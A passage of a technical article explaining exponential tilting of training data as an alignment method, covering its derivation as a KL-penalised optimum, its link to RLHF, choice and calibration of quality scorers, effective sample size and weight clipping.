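# Exponential tilting of training data as an alignment intervention

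## What it means to tilt a training set

Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each outcome in a distribution by the exponential of a score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Outcomes with high scores become more likely, and those with low scores become less likely. Actuaries began using it in the 1930s. In machine learning, the distribution is often a set of training data, and developers tilt it to change what a model learns. A developer who wants a language model to write less abuse, or to explain things more clearly, rates the training documents for that quality and gives the better ones more weight. This use of tilting is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

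Suppose a training set holds four documents, and a scorer (a separate model that rates text) gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Without tilting, each document makes up 25% of the training. Tilting gives each document a weight of exp(s/τ), where s is its score and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that the developer picks. With τ = 1, the weights are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives shares of about 64, 24, 9 and 3%. With τ = 2, the shares are about 46, 28, 17 and 10%, so the order is the same but the tilt is milder.

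In general terms, the base distribution p(x) is the distribution of the data before anybody intervenes, here 0.25 for each document. The weight is w(x) = exp(s(x)/τ). The normaliser Z is the average weight under the base distribution,

Z = Σ p(x) exp(s(x)/τ),

and the tilted distribution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/τ) / Z.

In the example, Z is 11.48/4, or 2.87. Dividing the weights by Z gives 2.58, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.13, which average 1, so the top document now counts 2.58 times as much as before. The second document's share falls slightly, from 25% to 24%, even though its score of 1 is well above the average of 0.5. The top document raises the average weight so much that a document gains share only if its score exceeds τ log Z (natural logarithm), which is about 1.05 here.

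Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. Notation varies. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) multiplies the score by λ, so λ is 1/τ and λ = 0 means no tilt. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), which is about training robots from recorded demonstrations, divides the score by β.

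### Training on weighted data

To see what a model makes of these weights, one needs to know what ordinary training does. A language model assigns a probability m(x) to any text x, by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training documents as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log m(x). For data with distribution p, that average loss is

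Σ p(x) (−log m(x)) = H(p) + KL(p‖m).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which the model cannot affect. The other term is the KL divergence, KL(p‖m) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)). It measures how far m is from p, and is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Lowering the loss therefore means bringing the model closer to the data, and the loss is lowest when m = p.

Multiplying each document's loss by w(x)/Z changes the average loss to Σ p(x) (w(x)/Z) (−log m(x)). Since p(x)w(x)/Z is q(x), this is the ordinary loss for a training set whose distribution is q, and its minimum is at m = q. Sampling documents with probabilities q(x) and training on them without weights gives the same expected loss. With the four documents at τ = 1, a developer can either scale the first document's gradient by 2.58 or show the model that document 2.58 times as often.

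Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, use the resampling version for diffusion models, which generate data by learning to turn noise into samples. They weight each training sample by an exponential, redraw the dataset using those weights, and train as usual. They also prove that the reweighted sample is asymptotically the best available estimate of the tilted distribution, meaning that as the sample grows, no other estimator built from the same data has a smaller worst-case error. The proof covers bounded distributions in one dimension, and they state that it extends directly to more. Because the result is asymptotic and the constants in their error bounds grow exponentially with the strength of the tilt, it guarantees little for a small dataset that is strongly tilted.

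All of this concerns the minimum of the loss. A network of finite size, after finite training, gets near that minimum at best.

### Why the weight is an exponential

Plenty of other functions turn a higher score into a higher weight. A developer could use the rank, or the square, or simply add a constant to make all the scores positive. The case for the exponential is that it solves a particular trade-off exactly. Let g be any distribution over the documents, and look for the g that maximises

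Σ g(x) s(x) − τ KL(g‖p).

The first term is the average score under g. The second penalizes divergence from the base distribution, with τ as the penalty per unit. The calculation appears in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* and takes four steps.

1. Add a multiplier c for the requirement that g sums to one. The quantity to maximise is then Σ g(x)s(x) − τ Σ g(x) log(g(x)/p(x)) + c(1 − Σ g(x)).
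2. Differentiate with respect to g(x) for one document and set the result to zero: s(x) − τ(log(g(x)/p(x)) + 1) − c = 0.
3. Solve for the logarithm: log(g(x)/p(x)) = s(x)/τ − 1 − c/τ. The last two terms are the same for every document.
4. Exponentiate: g(x) is p(x) exp(s(x)/τ) times a constant, and since g must sum to one the constant is 1/Z. So g = q.

The exponential enters at the fourth step, as the inverse of the logarithm inside the KL divergence.

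Setting a derivative to zero finds a stationary point, which need not be a maximum. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, close the gap in two lines. Writing out the divergence of any g from the tilted distribution q and rearranging gives

Σ g(x) s(x) − τ KL(g‖p) = τ log Z − τ KL(g‖q).

On the right-hand side, τ log Z is fixed and KL(g‖q) is never negative. The expression is therefore largest when KL(g‖q) is zero, which happens only at g = q.

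The four-document example confirms this. At τ = 1, leaving the data alone gives 0.50 (an average score of 0.5 with no penalty). Training on only the top document gives 2 − 1.39 = 0.61, and splitting the training evenly between the top two gives 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81. The tilt gives 1.49 − 0.44 = 1.05, which equals log Z, as expected.

The result can also be stated in a way that may be more useful for choosing between interventions. Kremer's *A Characterization of the Esscher-Transformation* shows that, among all distributions whose mean is at least a given target, where the target is higher than the original mean, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Keeping the top two documents gives an average score of 1.5 at a divergence of 0.69, while a tilt reaches the same average at about 0.45.

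The exponential is optimal for a developer who measures distance from the base by KL divergence, but Mandal and colleagues point out that other divergences lead to other forms of weight. KL divergence does not depend on what the documents contain. Moving training time from one algebra textbook to a nearly identical one adds as much divergence as moving it from algebra to poetry, if the probabilities are the same.

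### The same optimum in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes text, a reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. Developers who do this with rewards learned from human preferences usually subtract a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model. This is the objective just solved, with the starting model as p, the reward r as s and β as τ, so its optimum is the starting model tilted by exp(r/β).

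Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain why the KL penalty is needed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the model explores every possible text. They report that researchers have seen the effect in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where output became more repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the best policy is the tilted model, which has the form of a Bayesian posterior with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

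*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) selects pretraining text by quality, drawing documents with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the quality score. An appendix shows that training on this selection has the same optimum as pretraining on the whole corpus and then applying reinforcement learning, with the scorer as reward and τ as the penalty coefficient. This equivalence holds only if the corpus is large and the pretrained model has learned its distribution well.

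The two methods are also equivalent only in their optima. Weighted training minimises KL(q‖m), whereas penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(m‖q). Both divergences are zero when m equals q, so the methods share an optimum if the network can represent q. If it cannot, they produce different approximations of q, because the first divergence is large when the model gives little probability to text that q contains, and the second is large when the model produces text that q makes improbable. The scorer's task differs too. During reinforcement learning it has to judge whatever the model generates, while in a data tilt it judges only existing documents.

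### Very high and very low temperatures

The table shows the four documents' shares at several temperatures, along with the average score and the KL divergence from the base in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Intervention | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| τ = 10 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 21.4% | 0.62 | 0.006 |
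| τ = 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| τ = 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| τ = 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 1.98 | 1.29 |
| Keep scores of 1 or more | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.69 |

As τ grows, s/τ shrinks towards zero for every document, so all the weights approach 1 and the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution. As τ falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring document. When a developer samples k documents without replacement, as Wettig and colleagues do, this limit gives top-k selection, which keeps only the k highest-rated documents.

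The last row is a hard filter. It fits the same formula if we replace the scorer's rating with 0 for every document that passes and minus infinity for every document that fails, which gives weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0. Dividing these scores by τ doesn't change them, so temperature has no effect on a filter, and the threshold alone sets its strength. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with curses get probability zero, and all other texts keep their original relative probabilities.

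Successive tilts add up because their exponents sum. Tilting the four documents at τ = 2 and then tilting the result at τ = 2 again gives exactly the shares for τ = 1. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) uses this to fine-tune a generative model in small steps, each from one strength of tilt to the next. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, the scores change after each round of training, and the method puts the running total of a data point's scores in the exponent. Filtering or reweighting in several rounds should accumulate in the same way, so rounds that each look gentle can add up to a strong tilt.

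### Only the shares change

A tilt multiplies each document's probability by a weight, so a document with zero probability in the base distribution still has zero probability after tilting. If no document in the base distribution shows somebody admitting a mistake, no choice of score or temperature will add one. The derivation imposes the same restriction, because the KL divergence of g from p is infinite if g assigns positive probability to anything that has zero probability under p.

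Moitra and colleagues show how much of this comes from the choice of KL. They use a distribution with two equal humps, centred at −2 and 2, and a reward that peaks at 2. The KL-penalised optimum shrinks the left hump and enlarges the right one. They then penalise Wasserstein distance instead, which increases with how far probability has to move. Under that penalty, each point y moves to 1 + y/2, so the left hump's centre shifts to 0, where the original distribution had very little probability. In a training set, moving a point would correspond to rewriting a document.

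Tilting cannot add material that is absent from a corpus, and it is nearly as hard to make very rare material a substantial part of training. If one kind of document makes up one millionth of a corpus and scores five points above everything else, tilting at τ = 1 multiplies its weight relative to the rest by about 148, which raises its share of training to roughly 0.015%. Raising that share to 10% would take a gap of 11.6 points, and a tenth of training would then come from those few documents.

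Tilting can also change each source's share of the training data in unintended ways. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* proves that when data come from several sources, each source's new share is its old share times its average weight, divided by Z. Because the weights are exponential in the scores, a spread of scores raises a source's average weight for a given average score. Say the documents scoring 2 and −1 come from a web forum and those scoring 1 and 0 from a textbook. Both sources average 0.5, but after a tilt at τ = 1 the forum supplies 68% of the training and the textbook 32%. Wettig and colleagues avoid such shifts between the main parts of their corpus by fixing each part's proportion and selecting within it.

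### From insurance to language models

Exponential tilting is older than machine learning. The Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher introduced it in 1932 to estimate the chance that an insurer's total claims exceed some large sum. The standard approximation was good near the mean and poor in the tail, so, as Kremer explains, Esscher tilted the distribution until its mean equalled the large sum and applied the approximation there. Cramér, in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938; English translation 2018), used the same transform to prove what mathematicians regard as the first result of large deviation theory, the study of how quickly the probabilities of extreme averages shrink. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, used tilting in simulation. He estimated the chance that a running sum reaches its upper limit before its lower one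 by drawing from a tilted distribution and reweighting each result to cancel the tilt, and he identified the tilt that is asymptotically optimal. A developer who tilts training data does not cancel the tilt, because the aim is for it to affect the trained model.

Exponential weighting moved from estimation to learning through work in robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, built on a 1997 method by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that needed positive rewards so that they could act like probabilities. An exponential makes any reward positive. Peters and Schaal weighted each recorded action by its transformed reward, refitted the controller by weighted regression, and taught two simulated robot arms to follow set paths. The method is still called reward-weighted regression, the name they gave it, though not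 every version uses an exponential. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), for example, analyses one that weights by the return itself. Wettig and colleagues cite Peters and Schaal when they describe their own sampling rule as an implicit form of reward-weighted regression. They used the rule to select 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion to train each model.

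## Choosing the score and putting it on a scale

The formula exp(s/τ) accepts any number as a score. Two scorers can rank a corpus in the same order and still produce very different training sets, because the weights depend on the gaps between scores, and the gaps depend on the scorer's units. A value of τ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the scorer measures and on what scale.

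### Classifiers and density ratios

The simplest scorer is a classifier. A developer labels some documents good or bad (abusive or not, for instance), trains a model to predict the label, and gets a probability between 0 and 1 for every other document. Labelling is slow, so many developers instead collect a small set of text they trust, such as encyclopaedia articles, and train the classifier to tell that set apart from the raw corpus.

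The shortcut changes what the output means. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ideal classifier of this kind outputs r/(1 + r), where r is the density ratio, the document's probability in the trusted set divided by its probability in the corpus. An output of 0.99 means that r is 99. A document can score that high because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare in the corpus, and neither means that it is good.

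If s = log r and τ = 1, each document's weight is r. Multiplying the base distribution by r gives the distribution of the trusted set, so this tilt makes the training data imitate a target corpus. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues estimate r by counting. They sort the words and word pairs of each text into 10,000 buckets, measure how frequent each bucket is in the target and in the raw corpus, and multiply the ratios of the two frequencies together. This selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. They then continued training an existing language model on the selected text and tested it on eight classification tasks. Counting gave an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 83.8, compared with about 83.2 when they took r from a classifier's odds and 82.6 for random selection. The choice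 of target mattered more, since the worst target for each task lowered the score by 6% on average.

A developer may not want the model to imitate the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on the top-scoring fraction of a web corpus, using several trusted sets. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on school science questions, but for most of the sets it eventually made the models worse at predicting the trusted text. A hard filter on r removes documents that resemble ordinary web text, even if they also resemble parts of the trusted set. Weighting by r keeps those documents, so it is the better choice if the developer wants the model to write like the trusted set. The filter may work better if the set is only a rough guide to quality.

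### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Some qualities are hard to grade in isolation. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten texts by writing style, from the opening of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down to a string of random characters, and tested whether the language model GPT-3.5-turbo could reproduce their order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. Tau was 0.79 when the model compared texts in pairs and 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10. If there were no ties, the model ordered about 40 of the 45 pairs correctly by comparing texts and about 36 by grading them. This is thin evidence because the test covered only ten texts and one quality, and the gap probably varies between judges.

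The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into one number per text. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring text B to text A is

P(B over A) = σ(s_B − s_A), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If B's score equals A's, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring B. The chance rises to 73% if B scores 1 higher and 88% if B scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. The formula implies that exp(s_B − s_A) is the odds that the judge prefers B. So at τ = 1, if the judge prefers B to A nine times out of ten, B gets nine times A's weight.

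Wettig and colleagues built their scorer, QuRater, this way. They had GPT-3.5-turbo judge 250,000 pairs of snippets on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They presented each pair in both orders, because the model tended to favour a text because of its position, and collected 20 answers to estimate the model's confidence. The judgments cost $2,820. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to output one rating per criterion.

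QuRater agrees with GPT-3.5-turbo on over 93% of the held-out pairs for which GPT-3.5-turbo chose the same text at least 75% of the time. This excludes the closest calls, which make up between a quarter and a third of held-out pairs. The 93% figure measures agreement with another model, whose judgments Wettig and colleagues checked separately. They picked documents that were clearly high or low on each criterion, and GPT-3.5-turbo matched their preferences in over 97% of pairs for three criteria and 92% for facts and trivia.

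A scorer can reproduce its judge's choices faithfully and still measure the wrong thing. In *CritiQ*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare code, mathematics and logic texts, and kept the pairs on which three annotators agreed. A language model prompted with QuRater's criteria matched the annotators on 44% of pairs (facts and trivia, for mathematics) to 85% (educational value, for code). Guo and colleagues then had language models derive criteria from about 30 human judgments per domain and label 25,000 more pairs. A scorer trained on those labels matched the annotators on about 90% of pairs. Thirty careful human comparisons seem like little work for finding out whether a criterion fits the domain.

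Reward models usually learn from pairs too, but only from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the training data doesn't determine that constant. It cancels in a tilt only if it is the same for every prompt. Tilting a mixed dataset by raw rewards can therefore arbitrarily shift training weight from one prompt to another. Subtracting a reference reward for each prompt solves this. Wang and colleagues use the reward of a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness, and the 85th percentile of rewards among 64 sampled responses as the reference for helpfulness.

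### Scoring by held-out loss

The scorers so far rate a text by its properties. A developer may care more about how much training on the text would improve the model's predictions on a small held-out set of trusted examples. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for each candidate text. Assuming the examples are independent given the model, Bayes' rule implies that training on the candidate reduces loss on the held-out set by the same amount that training on the held-out set reduces loss on the candidate. One extra training run, on the held-out set, is then enough to score every candidate. An earlier method called RHO-Loss uses this approach.

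Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, remove the extra run as well. They put held-out examples in the model's prompt, since language models can pick up a pattern from examples there much as they do from training. The score is

s = (loss on the candidate) − (loss on the candidate with held-out examples in the prompt).

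They use the three held-out examples most similar to each candidate and, by default, score everything once before training. This adds about 1.5% to the running time, compared with 10% for RHO-Loss. In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o judged the reweighted models' answers closer to the reference answers than ordinarily trained models' answers in 71 to 85% of comparisons. The figure was 47 to 54% against RHO-Loss, which is about equal. The method also roughly tied with two others based on influence functions, which estimate an example's effect from gradients.

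In another test they corrupted 40% of the worked solutions to a set of school math problems. Llama-3-8B scored 53% after ordinary fine-tuning on this data and 80% with reweighting, close to the 82% it scored after training on clean data. It had scored 75% before any fine-tuning, so most of the benefit came from avoiding damage. These results depend on the held-out set, and a noisy or unrepresentative one would distort the score.

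Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and use the results as weights. They chose not to exponentiate because they worried that an exponential would exaggerate the differences. The score does have natural units for a tilt, though, because a loss is a negative log-probability. This makes exp(s) the candidate's probability with the held-out examples in the prompt divided by its probability without them, which is a kind of density ratio.

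### Probabilities, log-probabilities and odds

Suppose a classifier gives three equally common documents probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 of being good. The table shows each document's share of training at τ = 1, for three ways of turning the probability P into a score.

| Score | Weights | Shares of training | Top weight ÷ bottom weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.69, 1.65, 1.01 | 50%, 31%, 19% | 2.7 |
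| log P | 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 66%, 33%, 0.7% | 99 |
| log(P/(1 − P)) | 99, 1, 0.0101 | 99%, 1%, 0.01% | 9,801 |

If the score is P itself, weights at τ = 1 range only from exp(0) = 1 to exp(1) = e, so no document can count more than 2.72 times as much as another. In this example, a document that is almost certainly bad still gets 19% of the training. Lowering τ strengthens the tilt but does not reproduce the second row. At τ = 0.213, the top document outweighs the bottom one 99 to 1, as with log P, but it also outweighs the middle one 10 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 under log P.

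The second row has an exact meaning. With s = log P(good | x) and τ = 1, the weight exp(s) is simply P(good | x), and the normaliser Z is the average of these probabilities, which is the proportion of good documents in the base distribution. The tilted distribution is therefore

q(x) = p(x) P(good | x) / P(good) = p(x | good)

by Bayes' rule. This is the distribution of good documents, and a developer could sample from it by keeping each document with probability P(good | x). Wang and colleagues, who use this argument for reinforcement learning, allow other strengths by raising the probability to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.5 the weights become the squares, 0.98, 0.25 and 0.0001, which favour near-certain documents more than the definition of "good" calls for.

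The third row uses the log-odds, or logit, which most classifiers output before converting it to a probability. It is the right score for a classifier that separates a trusted set from the corpus, because that classifier's odds are the density ratio. It tilts far too hard for a classifier trained on good and bad labels, and raw Bradley-Terry rewards have the same defect. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Raw rewards multiply the second response's weight relative to the first by ten, though few readers could tell the two apart. Using log σ(r − r_ref), the log-probability of beating the reference, reduces the factor to 1.01.

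### Rescaling and length

If a scorer has no natural units, the developer needs a convention for scaling its scores. Wettig and colleagues divide the ratings on each criterion by their standard deviation, so that the variance is 1. At τ = 2, a document rated one standard deviation above another then gets exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times the other's weight, whichever criterion the developer picks. This makes temperatures comparable between criteria, but the gaps between ratings can no longer be read as odds, and the scale depends on the corpus. If all the documents are about equally good and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it magnifies trivial differences tenfold.

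Length can distort a score before any rescaling. Wettig and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to ignore length, but this was not enough, so they compared only snippets with equal numbers of tokens. Guo and colleagues grouped texts by length before pairing them. Length affects density ratios more mechanically, because each word or word pair multiplies the ratio. If each is 5% more common in the target, a text with 100 of them gets a weight of about 130, and a text with 200 gets about 17,000. Cutting the corpus into pieces of equal length avoids this problem.

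For long documents, Wettig and colleagues rate segments of up to 512 tokens and average the ratings, weighted by segment length. Averaging suits educational value but is less suitable for abuse. For example, if nine equally long segments each have a 0.99 probability of being acceptable and a tenth has 0.01, the average is 0.89, but the probability that all ten are acceptable, assuming independence, is 0.009.

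### Combining several scores

Adding scores in the exponent multiplies the weights. If the scores are log-probabilities, their sum is the log-probability that a document is good on every criterion, provided the judgments are independent given the text. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Summing raw rewards ranks the two equally, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases. Summing log-probabilities favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because its probabilities multiply to 0.81 and the other's to 0.45.

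A developer who wants documents that are good on any one criterion can instead sample separately for each criterion and merge the results, as Wettig and colleagues do in their "criteria mix". Merging averages the weights, so a document needs only one high score to get a high weight.

Adding correlated scores counts whatever they share twice, as if the developer had halved τ for that quality alone. *FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried several ways of combining QuRater's four ratings. Models trained on text chosen by a plain average of the normalised ratings scored 47.1 over eight tasks, slightly below the 47.5 from random selection. The paper's own method scored 50.0. It sorts the corpus into bands by each rating, has GPT-4o compare samples from each band with random documents, and replaces the rating with the band's win rate. It then gives less weight to ratings that overlap with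 the others or whose top band wins less often. The experiments selected the highest-rated text outright, so the result may not fully carry over to a mild tilt, but it shows that scaling ratings to unit variance does not by itself make them safe to add.

### Documents, sentences or tokens

A single document can hold both wanted and unwanted material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology knowledge. They filtered the training data either by document or by token, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering by token reduced biology ability less than filtering by document did.

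Scoring tokens is harder than scoring documents. The word "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, so the scorer has to read the text on both sides of it. The token classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 and the document classifier 0.94, though the two were measured against different labels. Token labels are also scarce, but Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier was only slightly worse when it was trained on sentence or document labels, with each token given the label of the sentence or document it came from.

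Unlike document weights, token weights each multiply the loss on a single prediction, so they tilt the distribution of the next token given the preceding text. If every possible next token has the same weight, that weight cancels and the ideal prediction doesn't change. Weighting individual tokens is sensible for vocabulary and facts. Honesty in an argument and clarity in an explanation are properties of a whole passage, so it is better to weight documents or long segments for them.

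### Checks before training

Held-out accuracy can be a misleading check on a quality classifier when good text is rare. If 5% of documents are good, a classifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an account of building an Arabic language model, describes two quality classifiers with high accuracy and an F1 of 0. F1 combines precision (the share of selected documents that are good) with recall (the share of good documents selected), so a zero means that neither classifier correctly identified any good documents.

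Accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by ten. Calibration measures whether the gaps between scores are the right size. If the scores are calibrated, people should find about 90% of documents with a predicted probability of 0.9 good, and the judge should prefer the higher-scoring text in about 88% of pairs with a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.

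The score's units determine whether high or low probabilities need the closest checking. With log P, confusing 0.99 with 0.999 changes a document's weight by 1%, while confusing 0.01 with 0.001 changes it tenfold. With log-odds, both errors change the weight about tenfold, but the error at high probabilities matters more because those documents dominate the training. It is also hard to detect, because 100 labelled documents would include an average of one bad document at a true probability of 0.99 and 0.1 bad documents at 0.999. Telling the two apart takes a thousand labels or more.

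Numbers of this kind cannot show whether a scorer has learned a related concept instead of the intended one. Wettig and colleagues read documents at the 5th, 30th, 70th and 95th percentiles of each rating, and noticed that some rated highly for educational value were only about schools and universities. They also found that English documents got higher ratings, although the prompt had told the judge to ignore language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a similar routine of reading the top and bottom 25 samples, comparing the ranking with an established classifier's, and reading the 20 documents that rose or fell the most.

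For an exponential tilt, it makes sense to also read a sample of documents drawn in proportion to their weights. If the scores follow a normal distribution with unit variance, the top 5% of documents supply 26% of the training at τ = 1 and 64% at τ = 0.5. A reader who stops at the 95th percentile sees none of these documents.

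## Setting the strength and keeping the weights even

A strong tilt concentrates the training on a few documents, so the model learns from much less text than the corpus contains. Effective sample size (ESS) measures how much less:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where both sums run over the documents. If n documents have equal weights, the ESS is n, and if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. A hard filter's ESS is the number of documents it keeps. For the four documents with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the ESS is 3.1 at τ = 2, 2.1 at τ = 1 and 1.04 at τ = 0.25.

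The formula comes from comparing the variances of a plain average and a weighted one. Suppose each document contributes a number, such as its loss, and these numbers are independent with variance v. A plain average of n of them has variance v/n. A weighted average has variance v Σ ŵ², where ŵ is a document's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The two variances match when n = 1/Σ ŵ², which is the ESS. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the same formula for importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. The derivation assumes that a document's weight is unrelated to how far its number lies from the average. A tilt can easily break this assumption. If the high-scoring documents also have the most variable losses, training is noisier than the ESS implies.

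### How quickly the data runs out

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cost of a tilt then follows in five steps.

1. The average weight Z is exp(μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), by the standard formula for the exponential of a normal variable.
2. Squaring a weight doubles its exponent, so the average squared weight is exp(2μ/τ + 2σ²/τ²).
3. In a large corpus, the effective share of the data (the ESS divided by the number of documents) is Z² divided by the average squared weight. This comes to exp(−σ²/τ²).
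4. Multiplying the normal density by exp(s/τ) and completing the square gives another normal density, with the same σ and a mean of μ + σ²/τ. The average score therefore rises by σ²/τ.
5. The KL divergence from the base is the new average score divided by τ, minus log Z, which is σ²/(2τ²).

The table gives the results for σ = 1. The last column is the share of documents a hard filter would keep to reach the same average score.

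| τ | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Effective share of the data | Hard filter with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 78% | 70% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 8.0 | about one ten-millionth | 0.008% |

Halving τ doubles the rise in the score but raises the effective share to its fourth power, so the share falls quickly as the score improves. The last column shows that below about τ = 1, a filter reaches the same average score with more effective data, even though it moves further from the base in KL divergence. The tilt has the smallest KL divergence of any distribution with its average score, but ESS depends on squared weights, and a strong exponential tilt gives a few documents enormous weights.

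The KL divergence gives a second, more lenient measure. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that a sample of roughly exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates in a fairly general setting. With normal scores, this is about 7 documents at τ = 0.5 and 3,000 at τ = 0.25. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) guarantees accuracy for bounded quantities only when the sample is much larger than the reciprocal of the effective share. That reciprocal is 55 at τ = 0.5 and almost nine million at τ = 0.25.

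*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to rare, very large weights. These dominate an average of squares, but KL dampens them by averaging the logarithms of the weights. The gap has no upper limit. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a tilt at τ = 1.5 has a divergence of only 0.9, but the average squared weight is infinite, so the effective share shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows. Real scores can have long tails like this, and scorer errors are one possible cause. ESS is the safer guide for setting a temperature, because the error bound that follows from the KL result falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

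### Choosing τ from a target

If the scores are normally distributed, the temperature τ that gives a chosen effective share is σ/√(ln(1/share)). For a share of 50%, τ is 1.20σ and the average score rises by 0.83σ. For a share of 10%, τ is 0.66σ and the average score rises by 1.52σ.

Real scores are rarely normal, but the developer can calculate the ESS directly from the scores instead of using the formula. The ESS never rises as τ falls, so the developer can try a temperature, compute the ESS, and raise or lower τ until the ESS reaches its target. For the four documents, a target of 3 gives τ ≈ 1.84. The calculation should use as much of the corpus as possible, because a small sample misses the rare documents with the largest weights and so tends to overstate the effective share.

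A limit on KL divergence can also set the temperature. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, prove that the divergence rises steadily with the strength of the tilt unless all the scores are equal, so each achievable limit corresponds to exactly one temperature. (Their τ multiplies the score, so it is the inverse of the τ used here.)

The right target for the effective share depends on how much text the training run will use. Suppose a developer has 300 billion tokens and plans to train on 30 billion. An effective share of 10% leaves 30 billion effective tokens, which is enough for the run. A share of 1.8% leaves only 5.4 billion, so the run would have to repeat its most heavily weighted documents many times.

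Some scores guarantee a minimum effective share. If s is the log-probability that a document is good and τ = 1, the weight is the probability itself. The square of a probability never exceeds the probability, so the effective share is at least the proportion of good documents. Log-odds give no such guarantee. For the three documents with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, the ESS is 1.8 with log-probabilities and 1.02 with log-odds.

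When the sample is too small for the tilt, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests either getting more samples or bringing the two distributions closer together. For training data, this means finding a larger corpus or raising τ. A developer who can do neither has to change the weights, and most ways of doing so make the model learn something other than the tilted distribution.

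### Clipping

Clipping replaces any weight above a ceiling with the ceiling, and any weight below a floor with the floor. Documents with weights above the ceiling all count equally, so the model isn't pushed further towards the best of them. Documents with weights below the floor count more in training than they would under the tilt alone.

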